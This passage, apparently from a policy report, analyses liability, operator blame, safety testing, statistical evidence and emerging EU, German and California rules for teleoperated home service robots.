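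Contracts work best between companies. A maker and an operator service can agree which of them ultimately pays for each kind of accident, as long as the injured person can still claim in full. The Directive lets a small software developer and the robot's maker agree that the maker won't recover compensation from the developer. The maker then has a strong reason to do its own testing of the policy.

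None of this helps a family if the company can't pay. One severe injury to a child could cost more than Tau had raised when it launched. Stewart warns in CLM that insurance may have gaps. A homeowner's policy might cover a guest injured by the robot, but insurers probably didn't write makers' product policies for a device that changes after sale. Most cyber policies exclude bodily injury. Before a first visit, a customer could reasonably ask for a certificate showing that the company's insurance covers injuries during both remote and independent operation.

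### Proposals for better rules

Suppose that the operator was careful, the robot had no defect that a court would recognise, and the child got hurt anyway because the policy met a scene nobody had foreseen. Under current law the child may get nothing. Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, propose that the manufacturer should pay in such cases:

| | Victim was careful | Victim was negligent |
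| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator was careful | Manufacturer pays | Victim bears the loss |
| Operator was negligent | Operator pays | Operator, victim or both, depending on the version of the rule |

They call this manufacturer residual liability. It applies to harm from a robot's decisions, and only if a human has some control over the robot. Its purpose is to give all three parties a reason to be careful. In their model,

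expected loss from accidents = (w × z / r) × p(x, y) × L

where w is how much the operator uses the robot, z is how active the potential victim is, r is what the manufacturer invests in the robot, including safety research, and L is the loss from one accident. The chance of an accident, p, falls as the operator's care x and the victim's care y rise.

If everyone is careful and the victim bears the loss, the manufacturer pays only r and saves nothing by raising it. If the manufacturer has to bear the loss as well, its total cost is the expected loss plus r, which is lowest at

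r = √(w × z × p × L)

If the product under the root is 100, the best investment is 10, which leaves an expected loss of 10 and a total cost of 20. Investing only 5 would raise the expected loss to 20 and the total to 25. An investment of 10 also costs society the least, so the manufacturer's interest matches the public's.

The rule would fill a gap, and it would spare families an argument about whether one bad movement proves a defect. It fits home robots less well, because Guerra and colleagues assume one operator and one manufacturer, but in a home the customer and the remote operator may each control part of what the robot does. If the maker employs the operator, the same company pays whether or not she was careful, so the rule gives her little extra reason to be careful. If a separate company employs her, the maker gains by blaming her. To absorb the claims, the maker could even set up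 an operator company that has hardly any assets. Requiring both companies to carry insurance would prevent the worst of this.

Calo (2011), in *Open Robotics*, worried that lawsuits would scare companies away from versatile robots. He defined "open" robots as those with no fixed purpose that run other people's software and accept other people's parts. He proposed that Congress protect their makers from lawsuits over what consumers do with the robots, much as it protects gun makers and websites from liability for some of their users' actions. He also suggested insuring robots individually, with premiums that reflect how much harm each could do.

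His immunity wouldn't apply to the arrangements in this report. Tau supplies the robot, the policy and the operator, so the consumer is hardly responsible for a bad movement. The case for immunity is better if a hobbyist installs a home-made cooking policy, but even there the comparison with websites is weak, because a child in the kitchen can't avoid a robot as easily as a reader can close a web page. The Directive offers a more modest solution that leaves room for open robots. A maker isn't liable for outside software merely because its robot can run it, but it remains liable for defects in its own product, such as a gripper that closes too hard.

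Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, thinks American courts can manage without a new system. An old negligence rule, res ipsa loquitur ("the thing speaks for itself"), lets a court infer carelessness from the accident itself. If a barrel falls out of a warehouse window, the victim doesn't have to explain who let go of it. Casey argues that detailed logs make such inferences easier when a robot is involved, and that nobody has to find the faulty line of code.

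His main example is the case of Oscar Nilsson, a motorcyclist who collided with a self-driving car from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise in San Francisco in 2017. The car began to change lanes at 12 miles an hour, returned to its original lane and clipped Nilsson, who had moved into the gap. The police blamed Nilsson. He sued, accusing the car itself of negligent driving. The parties settled in 2018, so no court ruled on that claim.

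Casey is right that a good record can replace a long argument about neural networks. In the fork accident, the plan numbers alone would justify an inference against the maker. But the traditional rule also requires that the defendant had exclusive control of the cause of the harm, and under shared control each company can point to the other. A California court dealt with this problem in a 1944 case about a patient who woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. It allowed an inference of negligence against all the staff who had been in charge of him and left them to explain what had happened. The same approach would suit a child who can't know whether a person or a policy moved the arm. It would also encourage both companies to keep records that could clear them.

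### Whether the operator deserves the blame

Whoever pays for an injury may not be the one who is blamed for it. An employer may pay and still dismiss the operator, or a prosecutor may charge her. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people close to an automated system tend to be blamed when it fails. A car's crumple zone protects passengers by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish argued that a human operator can similarly protect the technology and its makers by taking the blame, even if the operator had little real control.

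One of Elish's examples is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, after which much of the early blame fell on the control-room staff. A valve had stuck open, but the light on their panel went out because the system had sent the command to close the valve. The operator in the fork accident was in much the same position, because her screen showed the old plan as gone.

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), by Edmond Awad and colleagues, gives some support to Elish's concern. Participants judged imaginary accidents in which a car killed a pedestrian. Two drivers shared control of the car, and the second could override the first. Either could be a person or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, they blamed the machine less.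 In the Miami case, the driver and the car had also both failed, and the jury put twice as much fault on the driver as on Tesla, although one verdict can't show a general bias.

These cases were imaginary and put the driver inside the car, so people might judge a remote operator differently. They might be harsher because she faces no danger herself, or more lenient because she sees so little. If the bias carries over, the most worrying accidents are those in which a tired operator misses something and the robot also fails to slow down. Everyone may then agree that she should have looked, and the software fault may go uncorrected in the robots in every other home.

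The reply to Elish is that a trained professional who accepts control also accepts duties. We would not excuse an anaesthetist who reads the news during an operation on the grounds that the monitor should have beeped, and the family relies on the robot's operator in a similar way. If the operator could never be at fault, her employer would also find it harder to insist that she watch the kitchen.

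The first pedestrian death involving a self-driving test car, in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, offers evidence for both sides. Uber's safety driver had been looking at her phone, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber's software had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but failed to predict her path correctly, and the company had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Casey maintains that this was hardly a driverless accident, because the automated system wasn't ultimately responsible for the car. That fairly describes the job Uber gave the driver, but Uber had also asked one person to watch a mostly competent machine for hours, which people do badly, and had removed a safeguard against such lapses.

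An operator who accepts control should therefore be responsible only for what a trained person could do with the same camera view, delay and time to react. After an accident, the company can test this by recreating the scene in a simulator, mixing it in with routine work, and seeing how several other operators respond without warning. If most of them also hit the child, disciplining the first operator won't prevent the next accident. If nearly all of them stop in time, she probably bears some blame, though the company should still check how long she had been on shift.

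Operators also need protection from having to pay for ordinary mistakes themselves. California generally requires employers to cover losses that employees incur while doing their jobs, which should include most claims that arise because an operator failed to notice a child or took control clumsily. Freelancers and operators in other countries may have no such right. A company that hires them should promise the same protection in writing and give them access to the control record, which may be the only evidence that the robot moved by itself.

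## Testing and approving the whole arrangement

A company should find dangerous weaknesses before its robots enter homes. It should test the policy, the operator and the connection together as well as separately, because each can meet its own target while the three together fail.

Suppose a failure detector gives 2 seconds' warning before a glass falls, the operator reacts in 1.8 seconds, and the connection adds 0.4 seconds. Each figure might satisfy the engineer responsible for it, but help arrives after 2.2 seconds, which is 0.2 seconds after the glass falls.

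Multiplying separate failure rates can mislead too. Say the robot gets into danger on 1 visit in 100, and operators tested over a good connection miss 1 danger in 100. That suggests harm on 1 visit in 10,000. But if a tenth of the dangers arise while the connection is poor, and operators then miss half of them, the rate is

0.01 × (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.00059

or about 1 visit in 1,700.

Some weaknesses appear only when many robots need help at the same time. According to *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from Senator Dave Cortese's office, a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 reportedly stalled about 1,500 Waymo cars. Emergency responders who tried to contact driverless-car companies reportedly faced delays of up to 53 minutes. Testing one car could not have revealed these delays. A power cut could also disable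 the Wi-Fi in hundreds of homes at once.

### A test plan

The tests need a furnished mock-up home, the exact software that customers will get, the operators' real stations, and a connection that staff can slow down or cut. The pass conditions below are suggestions.

| Event | What staff do | Pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy failure | Jam a fork in the rack. In other runs, slip a wool jumper into a hot wash | The robot calls, or the operator steps in, before any damage |
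| Lost connection | Cut the video, the commands or both while the robot carries a pan of water | The robot reaches a safe posture without spilling and waits until an operator has looked again |
| Child nearby | Pull a child-sized dummy out from behind the kitchen island | The arm slows by itself and never touches the dummy |
| Cold operator | Connect someone who has just finished a call from another home | She knows what the robot is holding and who is in the room before she moves it |
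| Hand-back into disorder | Leave a drawer open, the rack half empty and a cup on the floor | The robot continues correctly or calls again, and never follows an old plan |
| Mass outage | Make the whole test fleet call at once | Every robot waits safely until someone answers |

A rule of no contact is easy to judge and leaves a safety margin, even though a gentle touch might not hurt a real child. The dummy should appear while the policy is in control, while the operator is steering, and within seconds of a transfer. Staff should also combine events, for example by sending the dummy in just after a hand-back over a slow connection. The operators shouldn't know the test events in advance, and some of them should be new to the job or near the end of a shift.

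The company should run the tests at the longest delay it is willing to accept in service. That delay then becomes an operating limit, and the robot should stop by itself if the delay on a customer's connection exceeds it.

If the robot hits the dummy or drops a knife even once, the whole software version should fail, however many runs went well. Creased shirts are acceptable below a set rate. The company has to write these conditions down before the first run, because afterwards it is easy to dismiss a collision as a freak event. After a repair, staff should repeat every test, because a change that makes the robot call an operator sooner, for instance, could overload the operators in the mass-outage test.

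The next stage is testing in real homes, at first with a technician in the room who can stop the robot. California already approves driverless cars in stages. Makers of light vehicles must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before they can apply to deploy them (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*).

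### What a record without injuries can prove

Suppose each visit carries the same probability p of serious harm. The chance of n visits in a row without any is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper limit on p is the value at which such a run would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

Newsroom America reported a couple of hundred cleanings for Tau by November 2026. Even if none of them caused serious harm, the upper limit on the rate of serious harm is 3/200, or 1.5 percent per visit. At that rate, a household with a weekly cleaning would have a 54 percent chance of serious harm within a year. Tau's true rate is probably much lower, since an operator attends every visit, but 200 visits are too few to show that.

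Showing that serious harm occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 visits takes 30,000 visits without any. Tau plans to reach 1,000 cleanings a week in San Francisco by 2027, CBS News reports, and at that pace it would need 30 weeks. If one visit caused serious harm, Tau would need about 47,000 visits instead. Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 may not be good enough, because at 1,000 visits a week someone would suffer serious harm every ten weeks on average.

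The calculation also treats all visits as alike. If a child is at home on one visit in ten, 30,000 visits include only 3,000 with a child, and the limit for those is 1 in 1,000. Similarly, a company that releases a new policy every four weeks collects only 4,000 visits per version, enough for a limit of about 1 in 1,300. It can pool visits across versions only if it has good reason to believe that no update made the robot more dangerous, so every release has to include the staged tests.

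Staged tests can also produce evidence faster, because staff create the danger on purpose. If a child walked up to the working robot on 2 of those 200 visits, the upper limit on such encounters is about 3.2 percent of visits. If the arm stops in time in all of 300 staged encounters, the upper limit on its failures is 1 percent. Multiplying the two limits gives an upper limit of roughly 1 visit in 3,000 on which a child approaches and the arm fails to stop in time, with at least 90 percent confidence. This estimate covers only one kind of danger and assumes that the dummy moves as unpredictably as a real child, but it is much stronger evidence than the 200 visits alone.

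### Why a falling intervention rate is weak evidence

Interventions per hour can fall because robots spend more of their time on chores that need less help, though a company may offer the drop as proof that its robots are getting safer. Suppose its robots need help 6 times an hour with laundry and twice an hour with vacuuming. In January they spend 100 hours on each, which averages 4 interventions an hour. By June they spend 50 hours on laundry and 250 on vacuuming, and the average falls to 2.7, although the robots are no better at either chore.

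The rate also falls if engineers raise the score at which the failure detector calls for help, although more failures then go unnoticed. It falls too if operators have more robots to watch and react more slowly, because the robot may have freed the fork or broken the plate by the time they look. A more cautious detector leads to more interventions and may make the robots safer.

For years, California asked companies testing self-driving cars to count "disengagements", times when the automated system gave up control or a driver took over. The California DMV says its 2026 rules focus on system failures, immobilized vehicles and hard braking, and also require data on miles travelled. These measures are a better model for home robots than disengagement counts, because they describe what the machine did instead of how often someone decided to intervene.

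The most useful figures for a home service would be harm and near misses per hour in each control mode, with the seconds after control transfers counted separately. A near miss needs a definition that software can apply, such as an arm moving faster than 25 centimetres a second within 30 centimetres of a person. The robot can count these events on board, so the company doesn't have to keep the video.

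The figures below are invented. They cover 1,000 hours of work with one two-minute intervention an hour.

| Period | Hours | Near misses | Near misses per 100 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy in control | 964 | 29 | 3 |
| Operator in control | 31 | 2 | 6.5 |
| First 10 seconds after a transfer | 5.6 | 5 | 90 |

Almost all of the extra risk comes right after a transfer, which the average over all 1,000 hours, 3.6 per 100, would not show. Engineers should therefore work on the takeover and hand-back first. The operator takes over when something is already going wrong, so her higher rate doesn't mean that she is more dangerous than the policy. To compare them fairly, the company would have to test both in the same staged situations.

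A robot can't count a near miss with someone it failed to detect, so the company should also ask customers about near misses after each visit and have people review a small sample of visits. It should also publish how long robots waited for an operator.

### Safety standards and EU law

The main international safety standard for home robots is ISO 13482. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots, including "mobile servant" robots that do chores. The revision, *Safety requirements for service robots*, covers service robots in both personal and commercial use, which should include both a robot owned by a family and one sent by a cleaning company. ISO registered the final draft for formal approval in July 2025 and still listed it as unpublished in June 2026. ISO's summary mentions functional safety (protective functions working reliably when needed) and physical contact between people and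 robots, but not remote operators.

Standards of this kind are voluntary, but EU law presumes that a product made to a "harmonised" standard meets the corresponding requirements. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia linked the draft to both the old machinery directive and the new Machinery Regulation in September 2025, but did not mark it as harmonised under either.

ISO has been developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright and so fall over when they lose power. Some of its methods should transfer to homes, but families can't keep children away from robots the way factories can.

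The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, addresses shared control more closely. Under its safety requirements, a failed or faulty wireless connection must not create a hazardous situation. Mobile machinery with an autonomous mode must have a supervisory function that lets a person receive information remotely, stop or restart the machine, or move it to a safe position. The machine must not be able to operate when that function is inactive. An outside body must assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. This could include a network that slows the robot's arm near a child, if it keeps learning, but not one that only folds shirts, since that performs no safety function.

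The Regulation may not cover every home robot, though, because it excludes household appliances that already fall under EU rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. A maker could argue that a laundry robot with Wi-Fi is such an appliance. Lawyers will probably disagree about whether the exclusion also applies to a humanoid that moves around the kitchen and uses a knife.

The AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, resist relying on it too much, and override or stop it. These requirements would suit a remote operator's job well, and the cold-operator test would be a good way to check them. But an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August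 2028 for AI built into products under other EU safety laws. How far the duties will cover home robots is uncertain, partly because that depends on whether the AI performs a safety function.

### Rules for remote driving

Germany regulates remote driving in more detail than any of these laws regulate remote operators in homes. Its regulation took effect on 1 December 2025 as a five-year trial, according to CMS's *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*. Under the official text, Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), the authority approves the vehicle, its remote-control equipment and the operator's station together as one system. If the owner changes any part, the vehicle must stay off public roads until the authority agrees to the change. A similar rule for robots would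 stop a company from sending a retrained policy into homes without a new approval. This would be slow for monthly updates, so a regulator might instead approve a fixed set of tests that every update has to pass.

Operator training must cover taking over and returning control, the causes and effects of delay, possible faults in the video, motion sickness, workload and situational awareness. An operator must be at least 21, have held a driving licence for three years, be employed by the vehicle's owner, and be in Germany while driving. People who are deaf or have severe hearing loss can't do the job. If a home service keeps its microphones off, none of its operators can hear what is happening in the home, so the service should have to show in tests that the robot is safe without sound.

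The regulation defines delay as the distance in metres that a vehicle travels without the operator's control because of slow data transmission. This is worth borrowing, because a limit in centimetres would cover both a robot arm's speed and its delay.

Germany's approval rules set no fixed ratio of operators to vehicles. The owner must document that enough qualified operators are available, and the authority must withdraw approval for the operating area if they no longer are. California legislators considered a stricter approach. Legislative analysts described a version of Senate Bill 1246 that required at least one remote worker for every three driverless passenger vehicles, and a second legislative analysis described a ratio of one to five. Waymo, which had about 70 agents for 3,000 cars, would have needed 1,000 under the one-to-three rule.

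Reason Foundation, an advocacy group that generally favours lighter regulation, called such mandates arbitrary in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*. It also objected that the bill treated remote drivers and remote assistants alike, although their tasks differ greatly. Both objections apply to homes, where the number of robots one operator can safely handle depends on the chore.

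According to CalMatters' summary of the enacted law, *SB 1246* (2026), companies must have enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions that may run at once. They must also report quarterly how fast technicians reach incidents. The summary contains no ratio. SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that a company may have to pay up to $10,000 for each vehicle that blocks emergency services for more than 30 minutes after officials ask for a technician. The law takes effect in July 2028. Its capacity rule would suit home robots better than a ratio if it also required enough operators for those sessions, because a video link is useless if nobody is free to watch it.

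### Permits now, or later

San Mateo County, just south of San Francisco, may become the first place to require permits for robots of this kind. In August 2026 its supervisors told staff to draft an ordinance (KQED, *San Mateo County Could Be First to Regulate Humanoid Robots*, 2026). They noted in their resolution that California has no comprehensive rules for the commercial use of humanoid robots. In mid-September they voted 4–0 to advance the ordinance, which covers businesses in the county's unincorporated areas (The Almanac, *San Mateo County advances rules for autonomous robots*, 2026).

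A proposed ordinance in a California county would require businesses to get a permit for a robot that has a lithium-ion battery, uses cameras or sensors, and works with some autonomy in spaces open to workers or the public. Businesses would also have to disclose safety information and plan for any workers the robot displaces. They could choose to redeploy those workers at equal pay or better, give them notice and severance, or pay into a retraining fund. TechSpot's *California county wants businesses replacing workers with robots to offer equal-pay jobs* (2026) reported on 18 September that final adoption was still pending and that the ordinance would take effect 30 days after adoption.

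The county permit would do little for San Francisco households that book Tau, because they live in another county. Even within the county, a private kitchen may not count as a space open to workers or the public, except perhaps when a nanny works there. A robot that a person steers from start to finish might need no permit, although it is just as heavy as an autonomous one. The published requirements cover the robot and local jobs, but not the operators or the connection. *County supervisor wants to regulate humanoid robots* (Palo Alto Daily Post, 2026) reported that Supervisor Ray Mueller originally proposed making applicants show that their robots have emergency kill switches. On a walking robot, a switch that simply cuts the power would itself be dangerous.

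Mueller's best argument for acting now, which he made to KQED, is that permit data would help the county judge risks such as fires and lost jobs. He also said he did not mean to prohibit the technology. Permit fees would help pay for the response to battery fires, which a firefighters' union spokesperson said burn hotter than ordinary fires and release more toxins. Julie Lind of the San Mateo Labor Council asked who is accountable when something goes wrong. Permits are also easier to introduce while a handful of companies serve a few hundred homes than after thousands of families own a robot.

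The case for waiting is that nobody yet knows what a mature home robot will look like. Ken Goldberg expects useful humanoids to take at least another decade. He compares the 100,000 years' worth of data used to train language models with the roughly one year in the largest humanoid dataset. Rules written for today's prototypes could soon be obsolete, and a small company may not be able to afford a different permit in every county. A badly chosen requirement, such as a fixed staffing ratio, could also make the service too expensive to run without protecting anyone.

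Goldberg told KQED that it isn't a bad idea to start thinking about legislation. His doubts about the robots are also a reason to regulate their testing, since companies are already sending immature machines into homes to gather data. A state could begin with a permit that requires the staged tests, injury and near-miss reports for each control mode, and proof that enough operators are on duty, but leaves the choice of robot and staffing ratio to the company. The California DMV can already restrict a driverless fleet's size, location and speed when public safety requires it. A regulator with similar powers over home robots could approve laundry in 1,000 homes but withhold approval for cooking, or for visits with small children present, until the company had evidence to support them.
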